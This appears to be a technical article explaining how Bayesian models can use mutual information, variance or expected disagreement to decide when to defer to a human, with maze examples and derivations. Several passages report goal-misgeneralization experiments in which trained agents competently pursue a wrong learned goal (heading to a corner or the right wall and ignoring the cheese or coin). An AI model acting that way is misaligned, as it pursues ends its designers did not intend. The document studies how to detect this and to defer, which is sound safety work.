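# Mutual information, variance and expected disagreement as triggers for deferral in Bayesian models

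## What does it mean for a Bayesian model to defer when its hypotheses disagree?

A Bayesian model is a statistical model that holds several possible explanations of its data, called hypotheses, and assigns a probability to each. The model defers when it declines to answer or act on an input and passes the decision to a human or another safe fallback. If nobody takes over, this is usually called abstention. A designer chooses a score that the model can compute for every input and a threshold above which it defers, which together make a trigger. A natural score is how much the hypotheses disagree about the input. The three usual measures of this disagreement are mutual information, variance and expected disagreement, and they can lead the model to defer on different inputs.

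### Hypotheses, posterior weights and the averaged prediction

Suppose designers train an agent to get out of mazes by rewarding it for reaching the exit. In every training maze, the exit is green and on the right. The designers might want the agent to "reach the green exit" or to "go right", and the training record fits both equally well. The agent then enters a maze with a green exit on the left.

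Each of the two accounts is a hypothesis, written $\theta$: one candidate account of how inputs lead to outcomes, or of what the designers want. For Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, a hypothesis is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each possible outcome. A great deal of machine learning picks one such function after training and throws the rest away. A Bayesian model keeps them all. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it in the light of the data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

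$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The left-hand side is the posterior weight of the hypothesis. In the maze example, the training data don't change this weight. Both hypotheses predict a reward in the same place in every training maze, so the data are equally probable under each, and the factor $p(D \mid \theta)$ cancels. If the two hypotheses start at 50% each, they stay at 50% each however many training mazes the model sees.

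To make a prediction for a new input $x$, the model averages the hypotheses' predictions, counting each in proportion to its posterior weight:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\, p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

The averaged prediction (the posterior predictive distribution) weights each hypothesis's prediction by its posterior probability. In the new maze, "reach the green exit" gives a probability of 1 that left is correct, and "go right" gives 0. With posterior weights of 50% each, the averaged prediction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 50%. With weights of 90% on "reach the green exit" and 10% on "go right", it would be 90%.

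The maze is a simplified version of real experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on computer-generated mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random spots, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They found similar behaviour in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reported that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline that cycled at random through rightward moves and jumps. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the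 preference came from quirks of the learning method.

These agents had no explicit list of candidate goals. Each ended up with one way of behaving and made no calculation that could have revealed a conflict. The Bayesian approach is attractive because the model still holds both hypotheses, "reach the green exit" and "go right", when the exit moves, and can compare the actions they imply.

### Two kinds of uncertainty behind one number

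Entropy is the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities $p(y)$, it equals $-\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$ bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

The averaged prediction in the left-exit maze is 50/50, so its entropy is 1 bit. In a second maze, the green exit is on the right, as in training, but two doors lead to it, an upper and a lower one. A random mechanism locks one of them before each run, and nothing in view shows which. The two hypotheses now agree on the exit, and both give the upper door a 50% chance of being open.

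| Maze | "Reach the green exit" | "Go right" | Averaged prediction | Its entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit on the left: is left correct? | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Two doors: is the upper one open? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |

The uncertainty about the left-hand exit is epistemic, meaning that it comes entirely from not knowing which hypothesis about the designers' goal is true. It would disappear if the agent learned the goal. The uncertainty about the doors is aleatoric, meaning that it would remain even then.

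A trigger that uses only the averaged prediction cannot distinguish the two mazes. That prediction is 50% in both, so the trigger's score is also the same, and no threshold will make the model defer in one and act in the other. This holds for entropy, the probability of the most likely outcome, and any other function of the averaged prediction. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes a practical consequence in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. A model that chooses by total entropy will select inputs that are just noisy, and it learns little from their labels.

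The mazes differ in their pairs of predictions before averaging. Each pair, with its posterior weights, forms a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. A score has to use this second-order distribution to identify epistemic uncertainty.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic variability depends on how the designer sets up the model, though. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the available features and hypotheses. If the agent is given a camera that shows the lock, it could learn to predict the state of the doors.

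### Deferral as a rule with a price

A deferral rule has a score $s(x)$, a threshold $t$ and a penalty $c$ for asking. The model defers when $s(x) > t$ and acts otherwise. The penalty accounts for the human's time, the delay and anything else a question uses up, in the same units as the loss from a mistake.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the classical version, Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting, $c$. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) proves that the rule is optimal for any loss function. On each input the model incurs either the expected loss from answering or $c$, and its choice on one input does not affect the loss on another. Choosing the smaller loss on each input therefore minimizes the average loss. If the two are equal,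 either choice is optimal.

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss from giving the most likely answer is one minus its probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which rejecting has a loss of 0.2, so the model answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8. If rejecting had a loss of 0.5 or more, the model would never reject, because even a random guess between two classes is wrong only half the time.

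Stakes affect deferral through the loss function. In a version of the left-exit maze, the averaged prediction is 90% for left and asking has a loss of 0.2. If a wrong turn has a loss of 1, the expected loss from going left is 0.1, so the agent goes left. If a wrong turn has a loss of 10, the expected loss from going left is 1, so the agent asks.

Chow's result assumes that the true probabilities are known, which they rarely are in practice. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data. The Bayesian response is to replace the true probabilities with the averaged prediction. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, call the resulting expected loss the "total uncertainty" because it combines the aleatoric and epistemic parts. The Bayesian form of Chow's rule therefore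 has the limitation described above, and defers in both of the 50% mazes or in neither.

How much this matters depends on what the human knows. Coverage is the share of cases that the model handles without asking the human, and it is usually paired with selective risk, the average loss on those cases. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 mazes: 850 like the ones in training, which it always solves, 50 with the exit on the left, and 100 with the two doors. Each mistake adds a loss of 1, and each question adds a loss of 0.2. The human knows which goal is the right one but cannot see the lock either.

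| Policy | Coverage | Cost of questions | Expected mistakes, agent and human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 100% | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Chow's rule on the averaged prediction | 85% | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Ask only when the exit is on the left | 95% | 10 | 50 | 60 |

In this example Chow's rule does worse than never asking, since the agent incurs the cost of deferring on 100 questions that the human can only answer by guessing. This is not entirely the rule's fault, because the cost of deferring should include the human's own expected mistakes. If the designer includes them, the cost in the two-door mazes rises to 0.7 and the agent correctly picks a door itself. But then the cost has to vary from input to input, and the designer has to know where the human's knowledge would help, which is close to the original problem of telling the two mazes apart. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*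 notes that the literature typically treats the cost as a constant. Franc and Paplham instead penalize the model only for the loss it would have avoided by knowing the true hypothesis.

Often nobody can say how large a loss to assign to deferral. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's set-up, which requires such a loss, with two that do not. One maximises coverage subject to an upper limit on selective risk, and the other minimises selective risk subject to a lower limit on coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of policy, a threshold on expected loss, with a random choice for inputs exactly on the threshold where necessary. They also show that the score need not equal the expected loss so long as it ranks inputs in the same order. With two possible answers and equal losses for either mistake, the entropy of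 the averaged prediction gives the same ranking, so replacing expected loss with entropy changes only the value of the threshold.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) sets a threshold for deferral without assigning a penalty to asking for help. The experimenters ran a CoinRun agent on its training levels and recorded the probability it gave to its favourite action at each step. On new levels, with the coin moved, the agent could ask an expert for an action whenever that probability fell below a chosen percentile of the recorded values, such as the 20th. The agent always did better with this help than without it. But it mostly asked after reaching the far right wall, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, where "get the coin" and "go right" first call for different actions. The recorded probability reflects a single network's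 uncertainty about its next action, which can be low even when the network has learned the wrong goal.

### Why safety researchers want such a trigger

An agent that can't cope with a new situation often just gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The obvious remedy is to train on situations where the goals lead to different behavior, such as mazes with the exit on the left. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops such a method and states that it requires these situations to be available before deployment, with reliable rewards. Where they are missing, a model that can at least detect the conflict between goals can ask for guidance.

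*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda, contains an early statement of the idea. It proposed training one model to predict what a user wants from the user's feedback, and training an agent to maximise the reward which that model predicts. The agent is only as good as the reward model, which may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training data, so Leike and colleagues wanted the reward model to express its uncertainty. During training, this would show which situations most needed the user's feedback. Afterwards, the agent could "defer to the human or fall back to risk-averse decision making" when uncertainty was large. They wrote that handling unfamiliar situations reliably would take better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide.

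There are two types of rules for deciding when disagreement among hypotheses should lead a model to defer. Under the first, the model defers when a score such as mutual information, variance or expected disagreement, which weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability, passes a threshold. Under the second, called unanimity rules, the model acts only if every hypothesis in a stated plausible set agrees, so it defers if even one disagrees, however low that hypothesis's posterior probability.

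## How are mutual information, variance and expected disagreement calculated?

All three measures are calculated from the probability that each hypothesis gives to each outcome and the posterior weight of each hypothesis. Here $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$ under one hypothesis, $\mu_k$ is the probability of $k$ in the averaged prediction, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over the hypotheses by posterior weight. If every hypothesis makes the same prediction, all three measures are zero.

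### Mutual information

Mutual information is how much the agent expects to learn about which hypothesis is true by observing the outcome. In the left-exit maze, with a weight of 50% on each hypothesis, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about the designers' goal. Finding out which direction was correct would tell it the goal, so the mutual information is 1 bit. In the two-door maze, the agent learns nothing about the goal from finding out which door was open, because both hypotheses gave that outcome the same probability.

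In general, with $H$ for entropy,

$$I(\theta; y) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta \mid y)\big]$$

The first term is the current entropy of the posterior weights. The second is their entropy after the model is updated on the outcome $y$, averaged over the possible values of $y$.

This is hard to compute for a large model. A neural network's posterior covers a huge number of parameters, and the formula requires a fresh posterior for every possible outcome of every input. The way around this uses the joint entropy of the hypothesis and the outcome, which can be split in two ways:

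$$H(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta)\big] = H(y) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta \mid y)\big]$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(\theta; y) = H(\mu) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p)\big]$$

Here $H(\mu)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second term is the average entropy of the hypotheses' own predictions. The formula uses only the current posterior. It is called the entropy decomposition when the first term is read as total uncertainty and the second as aleatoric uncertainty. For the left-exit maze it gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, because each hypothesis predicts the outcome with certainty. For the two-door maze it gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

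A third form shows what mutual information has to do with disagreement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Take the divergence of each hypothesis's prediction from the averaged prediction, and average over the hypotheses:

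$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{\mu_k}\Big] = -\sum_k \mu_k \log \mu_k - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p)\big] = I(\theta; y)$$

So mutual information is the average distance of the hypotheses from their own mean.

Suppose that "reach the green exit" has a weight of 99% in the left-exit maze and "go right" has 1%. The averaged prediction is then 99% for left. The divergence from this average is $\log_2(1/0.01)$, or 6.64 bits, for "go right" and 0.0145 bits for "reach the green exit". Weighting these by 1% and 99% gives a mutual information of 0.081 bits. This is small because "go right" has so little weight, even though its prediction is far from the average.

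The divergence also stays finite here, even though the two hypotheses flatly contradict each other. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, compare several reference points and note that only the averaged prediction guarantees a finite divergence. The average includes each hypothesis in proportion to its weight $w$, so that hypothesis's divergence from the average is at most $\log(1/w)$.

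In practice a model has a finite sample of hypotheses, such as $N$ separately trained networks. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the sample version, in which $p^{(n)}$ is the prediction of the $n$th network and $\bar p$ is the plain average:

$$I \approx H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(p^{(n)}\big)$$

Suppose five networks give probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 20% that left is correct. Their average is 70%, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The five separate entropies average 0.653 bits. Mutual information is the difference, about 0.23 bits.

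### From experimental design to BALD

The measure comes from statistics, where Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) used Shannon's entropy to define the information an experiment is expected to provide. Lindley applied it to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. MacKay's *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992) applied the same idea to Bayesian learning systems that choose their own training examples. MacKay also noted a weakness in these criteria, which is that they assume the hypothesis space is correct. If none of the hypotheses is true, information about which one is true may not be worth much.

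In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) calculated mutual information from outcome entropies to avoid computing the entropy of the parameters. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it favours inputs on which the average prediction is uncertain but the individual hypotheses are confident. They compared it with eight other ways of choosing examples. A method that used only total entropy did poorly on one artificial dataset, which had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. On many of the real datasets, total entropy did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

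In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) applied the same decomposition to networks that can represent complicated noise. They ran 150 rounds of data collection on three toy problems and scored the models by log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better. Choosing data by mutual information beat choosing by total entropy on two of the problems, scoring −1.79 against −1.92 on one and 1.18 against 0.57 on the other. On the third, the scores were almost equal (−2.04 and −2.06) because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together across the inputs.

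BALD's purpose was to choose training data, which only requires ranking the candidates and taking the top one. A deferral trigger needs a threshold, so someone has to decide how many bits of mutual information justify interrupting a human. A training label also improves the model's later predictions, whereas a human who takes over a decision may settle only that one case.

Mutual information counts everything the hypotheses disagree about, including things the human can't help with. Suppose the agent in the two-door maze also doesn't know how the lock is biased, and thinks the upper door is open either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. Each hypothesis now combines a goal with a bias, and mutual information rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, although the goals still don't conflict. Houlsby and colleagues give a version for such cases that first averages over the other parameters within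 each value of the parameters of interest. Averaging over the bias gives the upper door a 50% chance of being open under both goals, so the mutual information between the outcome and the goal is zero. A designer who wants the agent to ask only about goals should use this version.

### Variance

When the outcome is a number, such as a reward or a travel time, the usual measure is based on the law of total variance. Depeweg and colleagues present it alongside the entropy version:

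$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)\big]$$

The total variance of a prediction is the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric variance. The epistemic variance is the variance of the hypotheses' mean predictions, and the aleatoric variance is the average variance within each hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a maze will take 20 steps on average and another predicts 30, each with a standard deviation of 3 steps and a weight of 50%. The means are each 5 steps from their average, so the epistemic variance is 5² = 25. The aleatoric variance is 3² = 9, and the total is 34.

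These figures are in squared steps, which are hard to interpret. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots where this matters, but the epistemic and aleatoric parts then no longer sum to the total. For example, 5 steps of epistemic uncertainty and 3 of aleatoric give a total of 5.8 steps rather than 8.

Epistemic variance measures only how much the hypotheses' mean predictions differ. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, one predicting exactly 25 steps and the other predicting 15 or 35 with equal probability. Both means are 25, so the epistemic variance is zero and a variance trigger would never fire. But a single run would show which hypothesis is true, so the mutual information is one bit. Missing this is a fault only if the decision depends on something besides the mean.

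For labels, the same law applies to one label at a time. Code the outcome as 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The mean prediction of a hypothesis is then $p_k$, and its noise is $p_k(1 - p_k)$, so

$$\mu_k(1-\mu_k) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_k) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_k(1-p_k)\big]$$

With 50/50 weights in the left-exit maze, the probability of left is 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so the variance is 0.25, the largest possible value. For the five networks, the variance is 0.068.

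Each label has its own variance, and authors combine these variances differently. Smith and Gal take the mean over the labels, while others add them up. With two labels, $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, so both labels have the same variance. The mean is then $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ and the sum is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$. If the number of labels is fixed, the mean and the sum rank inputs identically, but a threshold set for one is wrong for the other.

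### Expected disagreement

Expected disagreement grew out of a method for choosing training examples by vote. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) considers a learner whose hypotheses give a definite yes or no to every input. Training rules out the hypotheses that got any example wrong, and the rest are equally probable. A new input splits the remaining hypotheses into a "yes" group and a "no" group, and the correct label eliminates one group. The expected information from the label is the entropy of the split, which is highest, at 1 bit, when the groups are equal in size.

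Measuring the groups exactly is usually impractical, so Seung and colleagues drew a committee at random from the remaining hypotheses and asked for the label of an input on which the committee split evenly. One of their test cases was a game in which the learner has to locate a number between 0 and 1 and is told only whether each guess is too high or too low. The expected error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of guesses when they are random, but exponentially when a committee is used to choose them. As the committee grows, each guess comes closer to halving the remaining interval.

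*Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) describes a simpler form that draws only two hypotheses at random from the posterior and asks for the label if they disagree. If hypotheses holding a share $w$ of the posterior weight predict "yes" and the rest predict "no", two draws disagree with probability $2w(1-w)$, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.0198 for a split of 99 to 1.

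The two-draw test needs a correction when each hypothesis is uncertain about the label. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan give the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A classifier that has learned this will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time, and more training won't help. If each hypothesis instead draws a label at random from its own probabilities, two draws will often differ even if the hypotheses are identical, so the noise within each hypothesis has to be removed from the score.

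First draw two hypotheses independently and sample a label from each. Each label has probability $\mu_k$ of being $k$, and the draws are independent, so

$$P(\text{different labels, two hypotheses}) = 1 - \sum_k \mu_k^2$$

Then draw one hypothesis and sample two labels from it:

$$P(\text{different labels, one hypothesis}) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_k p_k^2\Big]$$

Expected disagreement is the first probability minus the second:

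$$\sum_k \Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_k^2\big] - \mu_k^2\Big) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_k)$$

Expected disagreement equals the sum of the label-by-label variances, or $2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$ with two labels, so a trigger based on either measure will defer on the same inputs once its threshold is adjusted. The two can differ only for numerical outcomes. Even there, a committee can measure disagreement by the variance of its members' mean predictions, which is the epistemic variance. *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (Riis, Antunes and colleagues, 2022) does this with hypotheses drawn from a posterior.

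Leaving out the subtraction is a serious mistake. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) examined a proposal to estimate a network's error rate from how often two separately trained copies disagree, and pointed out that the disagreement rate measures overall uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty. The formula $1 - \sum_k \mu_k^2$ uses only the averaged prediction, so it gives 0.5 in both the left-exit maze and the two-door maze. Subtracting the disagreement within each hypothesis leaves 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

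In an ensemble, the formula's two independent draws will sometimes pick the same network. Comparing only distinct pairs makes the score larger by a factor of $N/(N-1)$, so the five networks score 0.17 instead of 0.136. Dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$ increases a variance by the same factor.

### Other measures built on committees

Vote entropy is the entropy of the committee's votes when each member votes for its most probable label. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) traces it to a 1996 paper by Engelson and Dagan. If every member gives its label a probability of 100%, vote entropy equals mutual information. Otherwise it can be far larger, because a member that gives a label 51% casts the same vote as one that gives it 100%. Four of the five networks vote left, so their vote entropy is 0.72 bits, three times their mutual information.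 Houlsby and colleagues made the same criticism of committee votes in general, and found that query by committee did poorly on their noisy dataset.

A different approach compares the hypotheses with each other instead of with their average. Schweighofer and colleagues include this pairwise divergence among their measures, having proposed it in an earlier paper as an improvement on mutual information for certain settings:

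$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'})\big] = I(\theta; y) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p_{\theta'})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two independent draws from the posterior. The extra term can't be negative, so pairwise divergence is never smaller than mutual information. In the left-exit maze, each hypothesis assigns zero probability to the other's answer, so pairwise divergence is infinite whether the weights are 50/50 or 99/1.

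That could help catch a low-weight hypothesis that disagrees with the others, but only if the zeros are exact. If the hypotheses gave probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% instead of 1 and 0, the score would be about 5 bits with even weights and 0.2 bits with weights of 99/1. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, so in practice the score would depend heavily on how close to zero their smallest probabilities were.

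### How variance approximates mutual information

Several researchers had used the variance of a network's predicted probabilities without much justification, and it worked about as well as mutual information. To explain why, Smith and Gal replaced $\ln p$ in the formula for mutual information with the first term of its series, $p - 1$. This gives $\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(p_k)$, the expected disagreement, which treats every label alike, however rare it is.

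Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy itself around the averaged prediction. The second derivative of $-p_k \ln p_k$ is $-1/p_k$, so for a hypothesis whose prediction $p$ is close to $\mu$,

$$H(p) \approx H(\mu) + \sum_k (-1 - \ln \mu_k)(p_k - \mu_k) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(p_k - \mu_k)^2}{\mu_k}$$

Now average over the hypotheses. The middle term disappears, because $p_k - \mu_k$ averages to zero. The squared differences become variances, and subtracting the result from $H(\mu)$ leaves

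$$I(\theta; y) \approx \sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_k)}{2\mu_k}$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With two labels, it simplifies to $\mathrm{Var}(p) / \big(2\mu(1-\mu)\big)$. This equals the expected disagreement when both labels have an average probability of 50%. As one label becomes rarer, the same variance gives a larger value.

The approximation is accurate when the hypotheses give similar probabilities. If two equally weighted hypotheses give probabilities of 65% and 35%, the approximation is 0.045 nats and the exact value is 0.0457. For the five networks, the approximation is 0.162 nats and the exact value is 0.158.

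The approximation fails when some hypotheses give the outcome a probability of 1 and the rest give it a probability of 0. The variance is then $\mu(1-\mu)$, which cancels the denominator, and the formula returns 0.5 nats whatever the weights. This is 28% too low at 50/50, where the exact value is 0.693 nats, and about nine times too high at 99/1, where the exact value is 0.056 nats. A trigger based on the approximation would respond as strongly to a fully certain dissenting hypothesis with a weight of one in a million as to one with a weight of one half. A designer might want that, but mutual information itself falls toward zero as the dissenting hypothesis loses weight.

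Toure and Stephens supply a check for when the approximation breaks down. The next term in the expansion involves $m_{3,k}$, the average of $(p_k - \mu_k)^3$, which measures how lopsided the hypotheses' predictions are. They compare its size with that of the main term:

$$\rho_k = \frac{|m_{3,k}|}{3\,\mu_k\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_k)}$$

In their experiments, Toure and Stephens treat a value of $\rho$ above 0.3 as a warning. In the 99/1 conflict, $\rho$ is about 33 for the rare label, so the check works. At 50/50, the predictions are symmetric and $\rho$ is zero, so the check does not flag the estimate even though it is 28% too low. Adding the third-order term as a correction doesn't solve the problem because, as Toure and Stephens warn, it can make the score negative. In the 99/1 conflict, it would change the rare label's share from about 0.5 nats to about −15.7.

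Toure and Stephens use the approximation mainly to find out which labels the hypotheses disagree about. If a label's probability averages 1%, its variance can't exceed 0.0099, however sharply the hypotheses disagree about it. Dividing by $2\mu_k$ raises this limit to almost 0.5, so that disagreement about a rare but dangerous label, such as a severe grade of eye disease, isn't obscured by disagreement about common ones. Mutual information can also be split exactly into the terms $\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_k \ln (p_k/\mu_k)]$, one for each label, but Toure and Stephens note that each term still shrinks towards zero as its label becomes rare.

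### The measures in the maze

In the table's foggy maze, the agent can't see clearly where the exit is. Left has a 65% chance of being correct under "reach the green exit" and a 35% chance under "go right".

| Case | Posterior weights | Entropy of averaged prediction (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Its approximation (bits) | Variance of $p$ | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
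| Exit on the left | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Exit on the left | 99/1 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.72 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
| Two doors | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy maze | 50/50 | 1 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |

The low scores in the 99/1 row are the highest possible for an averaged prediction of 99%. Average entropy can't be negative, so mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, as Smith and Gal point out. The variance likewise can't exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$. When the averaged prediction is confident, all three measures stay low, however strongly the hypotheses conflict.

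The measures also rank the cases differently. The 99/1 conflict has higher mutual information than the foggy maze (0.081 bits against 0.066) but lower variance (0.0099 against 0.0225). An agent that defers above 0.07 bits of mutual information will ask for help in the 99/1 conflict and choose for itself in the foggy maze. An agent that defers above a variance of 0.015 will do the opposite.

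## Which measure is the right trigger for which decision?

To choose between a mutual-information trigger and a variance trigger, a designer has to specify what the agent loses when it is wrong.

### How a loss function determines a measure of uncertainty

A loss function assigns a number to every combination of an action and an outcome, with higher numbers for worse results. Given probabilities for the outcomes, an agent can find the action with the lowest expected loss. That lowest expected loss is a measure of uncertainty, because it is high when even the agent's best action is likely to turn out badly. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, credit this result to DeGroot (1962) and Dawid (1998). They conclude that choosing a loss function also determines the uncertainty measure.

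Suppose the agent has to estimate how many steps a maze will take, and its loss is its squared error. Its best estimate is the mean, and its expected loss is then the variance. If it has to report a probability for every outcome, its loss might be $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to what actually happened. It should then report the probabilities it actually holds, and its expected loss is their entropy. If it has to pick one label and loses 1 for a mistake, it should pick the most probable label, and its expected loss is one minus that label's probability.

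All three measures capture total uncertainty when applied to the averaged prediction, so they can't distinguish the left-exit maze from the two-door maze. A measure of epistemic uncertainty also needs to account for how well the agent would do if it knew the true hypothesis.

### Franc and Paplham's theorem

Franc and Paplham build this comparison into the loss function. Let $a$ be the model's answer, $y$ the outcome, and $a_\theta$ the best answer for someone who knows that $\theta$ is true. The model's loss is

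$$\ell(a, y) - \ell(a_\theta, y) \quad \text{if it answers, and} \quad c \quad \text{if it defers.}$$

The difference is the model's regret. In the two-door maze, an agent that picks the upper door and finds it locked has zero regret, because knowing the designers' goal would not have helped it pick a better door.

The theorem gives the rule with the lowest expected loss. The model should give its ordinary Bayesian answer $\hat a$ if the expected regret is at most $c$, and defer otherwise. The expected regret is

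$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\big[\ell(\hat a, y) - \ell(a_\theta, y)\big]$$

with the average taken over the posterior and over the outcomes that each hypothesis predicts.

The proof is the argument for Chow's rule with regret in place of loss. When the model answers, its answer has no effect on $\ell(a_\theta, y)$, so the answer that minimises expected regret is the one that minimises expected loss, $\hat a$. On each input, the expected penalty is then $R(x)$ for answering and $c$ for deferring, and the model should choose the smaller.

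Franc and Paplham work out the expected regret for three loss functions. For squared loss, let $m_\theta$ be the mean outcome under hypothesis $\theta$ and $m$ the mean of the averaged prediction. If $\theta$ is true, predicting $m$ has an expected loss equal to the noise plus $(m_\theta - m)^2$, and predicting $m_\theta$ has an expected loss equal to the noise alone. The noise cancels, which leaves the epistemic variance:

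$$R = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(m_\theta - m)^2\big]$$

Under log loss, the model reports the averaged prediction $\mu$, and someone who knew the true hypothesis would report its prediction $p$. The model's expected regret is the average of $\log p_y - \log \mu_y$ over hypotheses and outcomes $y$. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the hypotheses' predictions from their mean, which equals the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome.

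For zero-one loss, someone who knew the true hypothesis would pick its most probable label and be right with probability $\max_k p_k$. The model picks the most probable label in the averaged prediction. Its expected regret, the zero-one regret, is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_k p_k\big] - \max_k \mu_k$$

This measure is how much more often the agent would be right if it knew which hypothesis was true. It is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the left-exit maze with even weights, and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the two-door maze.

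Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier had already derived epistemic measures from a general class of loss functions in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). A proper scoring rule is a loss function for reported probabilities under which reporting what you believe minimizes your expected loss. A later version, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), describes epistemic uncertainty as the reduction in loss that a learner can expect from being told the true distribution. This is the same quantity as Franc and Paplham's expected regret, which they reached by asking when a model should defer.

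The general version also covers expected disagreement, which comes from the Brier loss. The Brier loss is the squared difference between each label's reported probability and its outcome (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others), summed over the labels. Under this loss, the expected regret is $\sum_k \mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_k)$.

| What the model has to produce | Loss | Total uncertainty | Expected regret |
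|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Squared error | Variance of the outcome | Epistemic variance |
| A probability for every label | Log loss | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Mutual information |
| A probability for every label | Brier loss | $1 - \sum_k \mu_k^2$ | Expected disagreement |
| One label or action | Zero-one loss | $1 - \max_k \mu_k$ | Zero-one regret |

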